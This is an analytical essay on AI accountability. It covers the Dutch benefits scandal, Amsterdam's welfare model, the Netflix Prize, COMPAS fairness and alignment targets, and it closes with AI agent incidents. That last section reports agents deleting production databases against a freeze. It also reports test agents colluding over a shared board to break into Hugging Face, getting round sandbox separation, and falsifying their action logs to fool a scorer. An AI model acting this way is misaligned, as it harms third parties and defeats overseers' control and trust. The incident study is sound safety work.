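In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the office's use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the tax authority still held records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, more than four years after it should have deleted them. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, concluded that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as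 the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. Nearly 70,000 parents later applied for compensation, and by 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims.

In a control structure for this system, the process at the bottom is paying the allowance to a family. The risk model selects files for caseworkers, who can stop a payment or demand money back. Managers give the caseworkers their instructions. Ministers answer for the office to parliament, which makes the law. The courts can overturn a decision, and the data protection authority can forbid a use of data. Feedback should travel upward, starting with parents' documents and complaints.

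| Controller | Control action | How it was unsafe | Feedback that was missing or had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Select an application for review | It selected people more readily if they lacked Dutch nationality | Reviews of selected files could not reveal errors in files that nobody opened |
| Caseworkers | Stop or reclaim the allowance | They reclaimed everything for small errors, and stopped payments for long periods | They got no reason for a score, and parents often did not learn which documents were missing |
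| Managers | Set the instructions | They kept to the harsh rule for too long | In 2017 the national ombudsman and one of the tax authority's own lawyers criticised the treatment of families |
| Ministers and parliament | Write and amend the law | They did not provide a general exception for hardship until 2020 | Parliament received incomplete information |
| Council of State | Overturn decisions | It corrected its interpretation too late | Parents' appeals reached it as separate cases |
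| Data protection authority | Stop unlawful uses of data | It acted years after the model came into use | Parents could not see that the model used their nationality, so they could not complain about it |

The table includes all four types of unsafe action and shows why the use of nationality, though a grave fault, explains only part of the harm. If the office had deleted that input, the model would probably have discriminated less, but caseworkers would still have ruined the families it selected. A more accurate model might even have made things worse. Suppose caseworkers check 1,000 files a year and find a small error in 300 of them. If a better model raises this to 600, twice as many families must repay in full, although the developers could report the change as a great improvement.

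The five traps lead to much the same diagnosis. An analysis of the score alone would have fallen into the framing trap by leaving out the repayment rule. The ripple effect was that a high score turned an ordinary parent into a suspect before any official had read the file. Solutionism also fits, since the office could have prevented many errors by writing clearer letters and helping parents correct their forms. The control structure additionally shows who could have intervened and what information they needed. But it does not explain why managers disregarded a warning. To explain that, an investigator has to study the political pressure to be tough on fraud.

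The analysis was made in hindsight, so it doesn't prove that an analyst in 2013 would have predicted the scandal. But the repayment rule was known at the time, and anyone who applied the four types to the action "reclaim the allowance" would soon have written down the case of a family with a small error.

### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam's officials knew all this when they developed Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for closer investigation. Guo, Geiger and Braun described the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

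The city hoped to investigate fewer people, catch more errors and treat applicants more fairly. It chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to individual inputs. The 15 inputs did not include nationality, gender or age. The training data came from about 3,400 earlier investigations. The city paid the consultancy Deloitte to look for bias and sought advice from its Participation Council, a body of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project because its members did not want the city to treat people who asked for help as potential fraudsters.

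In tests on stored data, the first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, although nationality was not an input. In response, the developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more. The disparity largely disappeared in further tests on stored data.

In 2023 the city ran a three-month pilot on about 1,600 real applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often than others. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did, and was no better at finding those that deserved investigation. The alderman responsible for welfare ended the project that November, after the city had spent roughly €500,000.

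The reversal has at least two possible explanations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the training data contained little information about applicants they had not investigated. Reweighting could even out the errors in those old cases without doing the same for new applicants. Some of the difference may also have been chance, because the pilot was small and the comparison between groups depended only on the even smaller number of people whom the model wrongly flagged. Either way, the city had no evidence that its correction worked on real applicants.

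Critics can fairly call the project a failure, because the city spent a lot of money and got no usable model, despite following most of the advice researchers give. The Participation Council raised the solutionism question early, but the city went ahead without settling it. If some applicants should not face this kind of suspicion at all, spreading wrongful flags evenly does not answer the objection.

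Still, the pilot was a success as responsible practice. The national benefits office used its model for years while families complained, whereas Amsterdam collected evidence within months and gave it to someone who had the authority to stop the project and did so. A review process is a safeguard only if it can end without deployment, as this one did. The city's mistake was the order of the work. Officials could have discussed the council's objection and compared the model with cheaper options, such as help with filling in forms, before paying for development.

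When the city stopped using the model, it went back to having caseworkers alone decide which applicants to investigate. That did not make the process fair, because caseworkers can be biased too. The city knows less about their faults than about the model's, so it should measure their wrongful investigations for each group as carefully as it measured the model's.

### Is the analysis too costly, and where does it end?

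Developers may object that studying a whole institution for every model release takes too much work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls STPA labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and notes that it is mainly used where lives are at stake. Leveson reports a comparison at a fertiliser plant that suggests it can take less work than an established method. Before the plant opened, one team examined it using HAZOP, which looks for deviations from normal operation. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a cause of a later hydrogen fire. A second team, which did not know about the fire, applied STPA to the same system and identified that cause with less than half as many people and in less than half the time. This is good evidence that STPA need not be slow, but it comes from one plant, and Leveson invented the method. She says the process industry needs more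 such comparisons. It is also harder to list the losses from a benefits model than from a chemical plant.

Language models might reduce the work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses them to carry out STPA, and applies the tool to the tool's own design. The analysis found hazards such as the tool emailing a report that still contained unresolved errors. People would therefore have to check the tool as well, which would offset some of the work saved.

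An analysis can often start small. Leveson and Thomas require only one controller, one control action and one controlled process. An official could have studied "caseworkers reclaim the allowance" in an afternoon, with no access to the model. The Dutch state has since committed billions of euros to compensation. This suggests that organisations should spend the most effort where a decision is severe and hard to reverse, however complex the model is. It does not show that every analysis is worth its cost, since most models will never cause a scandal.

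The other objection is that the analysis has no natural boundary. If it includes the caseworkers, it could also include their managers, the ministers above them, and the voters who wanted less fraud. Leveson and Thomas answer that analysts should include whatever the designers have some control over. The designers of a nuclear power station, for example, can control whether radioactive material escapes, but not the wind. Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can include everything, and advise analysts to include at least one technical and one social element and state clearly what they left out.

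The rule about control has a weakness when several organisations share a system. A contractor that built the Dutch model could have said that the repayment rule was outside its control, and the judges could have said the same about the model. Each could have done a competent analysis without examining how the model and the rule together caused the harm. A better rule is to follow each consequence of the model's output until it reaches somebody who can prevent or reverse the harm, even if that person works for another organisation. For the benefits model, the analysis would have to cover the managers who applied the repayment rule and the courts and parliament that could change it, but it would not have to explain voters' opinions. A developer who cannot control what these people decide can still warn them or refuse to supply the model.

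Even a well-chosen boundary will leave out some causes, but people can protect themselves against causes they have not foreseen. *Beyond Normal Accidents* points out that a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink. It adds that decisions about how much risk to accept for the sake of other goals go beyond engineering. In the Dutch case, Parliament could have set a limit on repayments and a general exception for hardship from the start. These measures would have protected families whether the error came from the model, a caseworker or a lost receipt.

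## Whose intentions and values should a system follow?

Amsterdam's officials and the city's Participation Council disagreed about whether a model should select welfare applicants for investigation at all, and better predictions would not have resolved their disagreement. Similar disagreements can arise over any machine learning system, because its developer, deployer, users and the people it affects may want different things from it.

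### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its film recommendations by at least 10 per cent. It published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for contestants to use, with the subscribers' names replaced by numbers. The competition could improve the company's product, and it gave researchers a large set of real data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the competition hugely influential.

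Removing the names did not make the records anonymous. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to pick out 99 per cent of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. A chat with a colleague about films might reveal that much. The researchers also compared the data with public ratings by a few dozen users of the film website IMDb and found two very strong matches. The sample was too small to show how many subscribers were at risk, and they could not confirm the matches independently. But a correct match would expose every rating the person had in the data, including any for films that hint at their politics or sexuality.

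Netflix still announced a second contest in 2009, with demographic data added. Four subscribers sued that December, partly under a federal law that protects video rental records. One of them, according to Courthouse News, was a lesbian mother from Ohio who sued as Jane Doe. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also questioned the plan. In March 2010 Netflix settled the lawsuit and canceled the contest, as The New York Times reported in *Netflix Cancels Contest Plans and Settles Suit* (2010).

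Subscribers wanted good recommendations as well as privacy, and many may not have minded who saw their ratings. Narayanan and Shmatikov answer that what matters is whether the data could breach any subscriber's privacy, not whether the average subscriber cares. Raji and Dobbe question whether Netflix would have compromised without a law protecting subscribers. In the letter that closed the FTC's inquiry, Mithal (2010) recorded a compromise in which Netflix promised to give any future data only to researchers who accepted contractual limits on its use.

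### The COMPAS risk score

Contracts could give Netflix and its subscribers most of what each wanted. The dispute over COMPAS was harder to resolve, because no score could have met both sides' demands in full. COMPAS is commercial software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, uses the defendant's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire to calculate a score from 1 to 10. The questionnaire does not ask about race.

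Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined the score in *Machine Bias* (2016). They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked which of them were charged with a new crime within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

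| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom the score flagged | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders whom the score missed | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their White counterparts to be flagged as a risk. Northpointe's researchers replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, 2016) that flagged defendants in both groups reoffended at nearly the same rate. They attributed the difference in false positives to the higher rate of reoffending among the Black defendants.

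Both sides had their figures right, but they measured different things. ProPublica measured what share of the people who did not reoffend the score had flagged, while Northpointe measured what share of flagged people went on to reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend has good reason to care about ProPublica's measure. A judge may care more about Northpointe's, because a judge sees only the flag and wants it to imply the same chance of reoffending for every defendant. People who fear becoming victims may care most about how many reoffenders the score misses, and it missed a larger share of White reoffenders than of Black reoffenders.

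### Why the score could not satisfy everyone

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

False positive rate = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The true positive rate is the share of reoffenders the score flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

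The identity comes from counting people. In a group of N people, p × N reoffend, and the score correctly flags that number times the true positive rate. For each person correctly flagged, it wrongly flags (1−PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the number who do not reoffend, (1−p) × N, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants, and PPV and the true positive rate are 0.6 in both. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the score flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60 per cent of everyone flagged, so the score also flags 200 of the 500 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. In the second group the base rate is 0.3, so the score flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 17 per cent.

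A court that wanted equal false positive rates would have to give up one of the other equalities. The table shows what would have to change in the first group if the second group's figures stayed fixed.

| | PPV | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second group, in every case | 60% | 60% | 17% |
| First group, with equal PPV and true positive rate | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| First group, with equal true and false positive rates | 78% | 60% | 17% |
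| First group, with equal PPV and false positive rate | 60% | 26% | 17% |

To achieve the third row, the developer would need a score that worked better for the first group than for the second. The court could achieve the fourth row by randomly ignoring more than half of the first group's flags, but it would then miss about three-quarters of that group's reoffenders.

The Broward County figures fit the identity. For Black defendants, the three terms are about 1.06, 0.59 and 0.72, which multiply to a false positive rate of 45 per cent. For White defendants, they are 0.65, 0.69 and 0.52, which gives 23 per cent. If the score had had the same PPV and true positive rate for White defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for White defendants would have been only about 27 per cent, so most of the gap would have remained.

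### What the identity rules out

If two groups have different base rates and the predictions are imperfect, the positive predictive value, true positive rate and false positive rate cannot all be equal across the groups. This also applies to a judge's predictions, so a court cannot avoid the conflict by replacing software with human judgment.

The gap does not have to be large. If PPV rose from 60 to 90 per cent in both invented groups and the true positive rate stayed the same, the false positive rates would fall to about 7 and 3 per cent. The first group's rate would still be more than double the second's, but the system would wrongly flag far fewer people.

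The identity doesn't show that Northpointe chose the right measure either. It also takes the base rates as given, but ProPublica's data recorded new charges, not new crimes. If police watch one group more closely, they will catch more of its offences, and its base rate will look higher than it is. A score trained on such data could have the same PPV for both groups and still exaggerate the difference between them.

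The harm of a false positive also depends on what the court does with the flag. A wrong flag harms a defendant far less if it leads to an offer of drug treatment or help finding work than if it leads to detention. A court may therefore be able to reduce the conflict by changing how it responds to a flag instead of changing the model.

### Instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values

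Once a court has decided whom a system should consider, it still has to decide what the system should follow, such as those people's intentions or their values. The philosopher Iason Gabriel set out the main possibilities in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). They could lead a film service to respond differently if a viewer asked for "something short" late on a Sunday night.

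| Target | What the service might do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Play a 30-second trailer, the shortest video it has | It takes her words too literally |
| Intentions | Suggest a half-hour comedy | It has to work out what she meant, and some people intend harm |
| Preferences | Start the thriller series that she usually watches for three hours | Her past choices may reflect habit or weak self-control |
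| Interests | Suggest that she go to bed | Somebody has to judge what is good for her |
| Values | Treat her and other people as they ought to be treated, for example by keeping her viewing records private | People disagree about what is right |

Gabriel also distinguishes the preferences people reveal through their choices from those they would have if they were well informed and thought clearly. Revealed preferences are much easier to measure, which helps explain why developers rely on them. Twitter's engagement ranking followed revealed preferences, while the simulated feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated wishes came closer to informed ones.

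Targets further down the table are not always better. A service that overrides a viewer's clear request so that they get more sleep is being paternalistic, and few people would want a calculator to take their interests into account before adding two numbers. But if a system applies the first four targets only to its user, it can neglect other people. A burglar's instructions, intentions and preferences may all agree, for example, without any of them reflecting the householder's wishes.

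Gabriel therefore favours values, in the form of principles that cover everyone. He thinks designers need principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept on reflection, and that they don't have to discover the true moral theory first. As possible sources of these principles, he considers widely shared ideas such as human rights, what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and methods for combining votes.

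### The operator and everyone else

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct from social alignment by whose goals count. A system is directly aligned if it achieves its operator's goals. Social alignment takes in the system's effects on wider groups or society as a whole, including what economists call externalities, which are harms to people who had no part in the decision. In the Netflix contest, the entrants' models could serve the company's goal perfectly while the release of the data harmed subscribers' privacy.

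The two kinds of failure need different remedies. An operator has its own reasons to fix a system that does not do what the operator wants, but it may have no such reason when the system serves it well and harms other people. Korinek and Balwit argue that governance has to handle such conflicts by enforcing existing rules on developers and operators and by creating new rules for AI systems themselves. The law on video rental records protected Netflix's subscribers in such a conflict. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) similarly describes regulation as the means of turning public values into duties for companies.

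The "operator" is often several parties. Northpointe built COMPAS, a court system bought it, and a judge reads the score. Northpointe may want a product that suits many counties, while a judge may want to defend a single decision to the public. A developer can satisfy its customer without helping the person who uses the product, let alone the defendant. Social alignment has a similar ambiguity, because "society" includes both defendants and future victims. Korinek and Balwit's distinction shows that somebody has to settle these conflicts, but it does not provide a way to do so. Even if every system followed its agreed target, the systems' combined effects could still be harmful.

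### Choosing principles by a fair process

Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose an answer in *A matter of principle?* (2025). They first consider two common targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", a formula AI developers use for chatbots. They find both incomplete because neither gives a system enough guidance when it deals with several parties in many settings. For example, a judge and a defendant can both ask for help, and helping one may harm the other.

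They also think the usual justification for these targets is the wrong kind. A company may choose "helpful, honest and harmless" because it makes a good product, but that is no justification to a person the product harms. In a society where people hold different beliefs, they argue, the operation of an AI system has to be justifiable to the people it affects. They conclude that developers should align systems with principles that come out of a fair process. People who dislike a principle would then still have a reason to accept it, much as voters can accept a government they voted against.

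Großmann replies that this moves the problem instead of solving it. People who disagree about which principles are right may also disagree about which process is fair. For a risk score, they would have to decide whether defendants, victims and taxpayers should all have a say, and whether a majority could outvote a small group that bears most of the harm. If they needed another fair process to settle these points, the difficulty would arise again.

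The objection shows that a fair process cannot give alignment a neutral foundation, but it matters less in practice because people often agree on procedures while disagreeing about results. Opponents in a lawsuit want different verdicts, yet both may accept that the judge should have no stake in the case and should hear both sides. People can also reject plainly unfair processes without agreeing on the best one. A developer that chooses a fairness measure in private and tells defendants nothing about it has not used a fair process on any reasonable view. Legal rights can also protect a minority by removing some options from the vote.

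Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson make a more modest claim in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They write that no group of experts, especially not technologists acting alone, "should unilaterally decide what risks count, what harms matter" and which values AI should follow (quoted in Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, 2024). Experts are still needed. A panel of citizens who didn't know Chouldechova's identity might demand equal rates of every kind and blame the developer for not delivering them. An expert can tell them which combinations are impossible, but her training gives her no special authority to choose among the rest.

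Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, explain why more research cannot always replace this choice. They distinguish uncertainty about norms from indeterminacy. When norms are uncertain, there is an accepted standard that a system could in principle learn, perhaps from people's behaviour. Indeterminacy means that people have not yet formed a standard or a consensus, so the system has nothing to learn. The COMPAS dispute was largely a case of indeterminacy. More data on defendants would have helped both sides estimate their figures more accurately, but it would not have shown which figure should count. Dobbe and colleagues therefore want AI safety to treat deliberation among the people concerned as a goal in itself, and to give those people ways to influence the design.

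To measure how widespread a conflict is, Kierans and colleagues define a group's misalignment on an issue as the chance that two randomly chosen members have incompatible goals. If ten subscribers split evenly over whether Netflix should publish its data, 25 of the 45 pairs disagree, so misalignment is 56 per cent. If nine are in favour and one is against, only nine pairs disagree, and misalignment is 20 per cent. The members may include AI systems as well as people, and two members can agree on one issue and disagree on another.

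The measure can help an organisation see where it needs to negotiate, but not whose claim is stronger. It can also make a serious objection look small. Kierans and colleagues weight how much each member cares from 0 to 1, then multiply each conflict by the geometric mean of the two members' weights. If the nine subscribers who favour publication care very little (0.1) and the one who objects cares as much as possible (1), the score falls from 20 to about 6 per cent, even though the objector may be someone in Jane Doe's position, with far more to lose than anyone else.

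Consultation helps little if the people consulted have no influence, as happened in Amsterdam. Wa Nkongolo describes a stronger proposal, public constitutional AI, in which citizens' assemblies would draft the principles that AI systems must follow. The paper compares theories and national laws, so it gives little evidence of how well such assemblies would work. They would also be slow, and a company that sells one model in a hundred countries could not easily follow different principles in each. The idea is better suited to local decisions, such as a county court's use of a risk score, because the affected people are easier to identify and the court can set its own terms.

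### What researchers say they are aligning

Developers and researchers have to say what a target is before anyone can judge whether it is fair. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) examines how often language processing researchers do so. The study started with more than 37,000 entries published between 2022 and August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main research archive. Keyword searches and automatic sorting reduced these to 790. Three trained annotators then read the titles and abstracts and kept the 281 papers that dealt with both text and the social side of alignment.

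The annotators labelled each paper with the behaviour that its authors were trying to produce, such as safety, fairness or factual accuracy. A paper could have more than one label. The most common was "underspecified", given to 69 papers, or about a quarter, followed by safety with 62. The figure of 69 probably overstates how many papers never define their target, because a paper may define it in the body but not in the abstract. The annotators also needed practice to agree on which papers belonged in the review. After discussion, their average agreement on whether a paper had a social side rose from 0.57 to 0.73, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

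Dönmez and Falenska then read part of the collection more closely. They found that researchers often poorly defined the target population, the people whose judgements or values the system was supposed to reflect. They describe this as a recurring pattern but do not give a percentage. Some researchers used "values" to mean whatever they could extract from users' ratings. Others took safety standards from existing datasets without checking whether the standards suited a different population. The review covers English-language work from one research community, and Dönmez and Falenska warn that other fields may define alignment differently.

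A claim that a system is aligned is hard to test if it doesn't specify whose values the system follows. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on ratings from 500 paid workers in one country and announces that it follows "human values". The ratings may be a reasonable guide to what those workers prefer, but a user in another country cannot know whether "human values" includes hers. Dönmez and Falenska recommend that researchers state what behaviour they want, which values or norms it should reflect and whose judgements they used. They also advise researchers not to call general preferences "human values" unless they can justify it. They accept that greater precision will not decide whose values should prevail.

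A court could apply the same advice before it buys a risk score. Its contract could define reoffending as a new conviction within two years, set a maximum false positive rate for each group, and require the vendor to test the score on defendants from the court's own county. The court could publish these terms and who agreed to them, and say how many more reoffenders it expects to miss because of the limits on false positives. Defendants' lawyers and victims' groups could then object to particular terms before the score affected anyone.

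## Do the failures of recent AI agents fit the same pattern?

COMPAS produces a score and a judge decides how to act on it, whereas an AI agent can also decide what to do and then do it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that takes in information from its surroundings, reasons with some autonomy and acts towards goals that a user has set. Most current agents consist of a language model with ordinary code around it, called scaffolding. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that this code passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser, a programming environment or a bank account, and returns the results to the model.

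An agent can therefore take many steps between one human instruction and the next. A journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs near him, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. A chatbot that misread the request in the same way could only have recommended a shop, and he could have ignored the recommendation. An agent's user may see only the result, after the chance to reject the action has passed. Actions are also harder to take back than advice, and they can affect people who never used the agent. While exploring a gym's booking system, another agent removed a member from a waiting list and then could not restore their place.

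### A deleted database

In July 2025 a company founder who had ordered a freeze repeatedly told Replit's coding agent to change nothing. The agent nevertheless ran commands that deleted the company's production database, which held its live data. It then reported that it had "deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze".

These details come mainly from the founder and do not show why the agent ignored the freeze. The model may have lost track of the instruction, misjudged what a command would do, or given more weight to finishing its task. Its confession does not establish the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible but false explanation of its actions.

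The instruction was clear, so what the agent did counts as a departure from its target. But the agent also had permission to delete live data. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition in a prompt is only a request, which other requests can outweigh. If the agent's account had been limited to reading the production database, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

In a later case, an agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine task and used an access token that was meant for managing web domains but could also delete data. A supervisor who reviewed the agent's work after each task would have been too late to prevent the deletion.

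### The break-in at Hugging Face

The evidence is much better for what OpenAI's agents did a year later. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also let two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour for six days. The three published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

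The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. In each, an agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI left out some of the safeguards that its public products have.

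Many of the tasks were impossible as set. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. On 8 July, stuck agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal service they all shared. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

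OpenAI's models write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators could read what the agents wrote about the attack. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another, which Großmann quotes, noted that the attack was out of scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A third stopped because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking" and that it should not join.

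Early reports, such as Fortune (2026), described the break-in as a search for answers to the test. But METR, which had about 1,300 transcripts, concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours they had found a general way to produce the flags. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would fail any agent that got its flag by the wrong route. The break-in gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check and they could have submitted their flags on the first day.

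Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

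METR's findings have limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled the investigators. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that any omission important to its conclusions is marked in the report.

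OpenAI has since changed its training and procedures. It withdrew the research model from use and built sandboxes with stricter isolation. It now rewards models for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely, and is training them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Automatic monitors must read the reasoning of every tool-using agent in training or tests whose model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

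### Misalignment or institutional failure?

The incident fits the definition of misalignment, because capable agents left their task and in many cases recorded that they were doing so. But it can also be read as a sociotechnical failure, since OpenAI had designed the test, the isolation and the monitoring, and all three had faults.

| Finding | Read as misalignment | Read as institutional failure |
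|---|---|---|
| Agents' reasoning described the attack as out of scope | They continued anyway | OpenAI had monitors that could read this reasoning, but did not run them on these tests |
| 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved | They attacked other systems instead of giving up | OpenAI set the tasks and gave agents no safe way to stop |
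| Agents that should have worked alone exchanged messages | They got round the separation | They shared a service that did not keep them apart |
| Attempts to cheat became more common during training | The model learned to look for ways round its limits | The training process rewarded some of these attempts |

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats the breach as an institutional failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy use by agents crashed the shared service, and OpenAI's security staff repaired it, unintentionally erasing the messages. The leaders of the repair did not know about the message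 board. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and its own alarm went off on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

Some agents refused to join under the same conditions as the others, so the conditions did not make the attack inevitable. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that were on the message board before the attack took part. OpenAI also reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold in this setting. The figure is the company's own, but it suggests that the setting had a very large effect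 on how the same models behaved.

The answer to more than one of the four questions for investigators is therefore "no". The agents could not do the impossible tasks, and they departed from instructions about which weakness to use. OpenAI's rewards were proxies for good work and had encouraged some of the behaviour it did not want. Most people would accept the aim of measuring a dangerous ability before release, but Hugging Face had not agreed to bear the risk. The failure had a mixture of causes, as Uber's did. Uber rarely looked at its recordings of operators, and OpenAI did not run its monitors. The agents' recorded reasoning is new compared with the Uber case. Uber's software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, whereas OpenAI's agents often described what was wrong with their actions and carried on.

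A disclosure by Anthropic provides a second test of the readings. On 30 July 2026 the company said that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported that month. The harm resembles that at Hugging Face, but the explanation may differ. Suppose evaluators tell a model to attack a practice target but connect it to a real company by mistake. If the model takes the company for the practice target, it is following its instructions and the evaluators are at fault. If it recognises that the target is real and continues, the model is also misaligned. Investigators can tell these cases apart only if they have the instructions and the model's recorded reasoning.

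### What 695 incidents add

Wang and colleagues looked for patterns across a much larger set of failures. They started with the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, two public collections of press reports and other sources that together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for titles that contained "agent" or "bot". After they removed duplicates and cases that did not fit, such as speculative systems and failures without harm, 695 incidents remained. The Hugging Face attack happened too late to be included.

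Two of the researchers read 200 incidents and described what had gone wrong between the agent and the people using or encountering it. They grouped these descriptions into 12 failure modes over more than sixteen rounds of revision. An incident could have several failure modes. They also recorded the agent's autonomy as low if a person took part in each of its contributions, and high if it worked alone between approvals or reports. The agent had low autonomy in 453 of the 695 incidents. Many of these involved ordinary chatbots, which the researchers' broad definition of an agent includes.

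| Failure mode | Incidents | With high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| *During the interaction* | | |
| People do not know they are dealing with AI, or in what role it acts | 88 | 25 |
| They cannot tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| They cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| They cannot easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| It goes beyond what the user asked | 261 | 91 |
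| *When something goes wrong* | | |
| Nobody notices the error in time | 152 | 38 |
| People see the problem but have no time to act | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or properly repair the harm | 42 | 20 |
| *Over time* | | |
| Its behaviour drifts away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
| It keeps or extends authority given for another purpose | 44 | 28 |
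| Users come to depend on it in unhealthy ways | 54 | 5 |

Two coders separately labeled a sample of 139 incidents and agreed well on both the failure modes and the level of autonomy. The researchers also read 280 records that their search had excluded and found 23 that belonged in the study, none of which needed a new category.

All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but took different forms. An error that nobody can repair is usually a recurring false statement when a chatbot makes it, but may be a deleted disk when an agent does. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation sets up the agent as well as on the model. This setup includes how much the agent does between human checks, whether a check comes before the step that matters, and what the agent has permission to change. If Operator had only been able to report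 prices, it would have given the journalist a list of eggs instead of buying them.

The study also shows why some common safeguards are weaker than they seem. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems. In December 2025, its coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed this rule, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent delete her emails but could not stop it from her phone, and it had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer.

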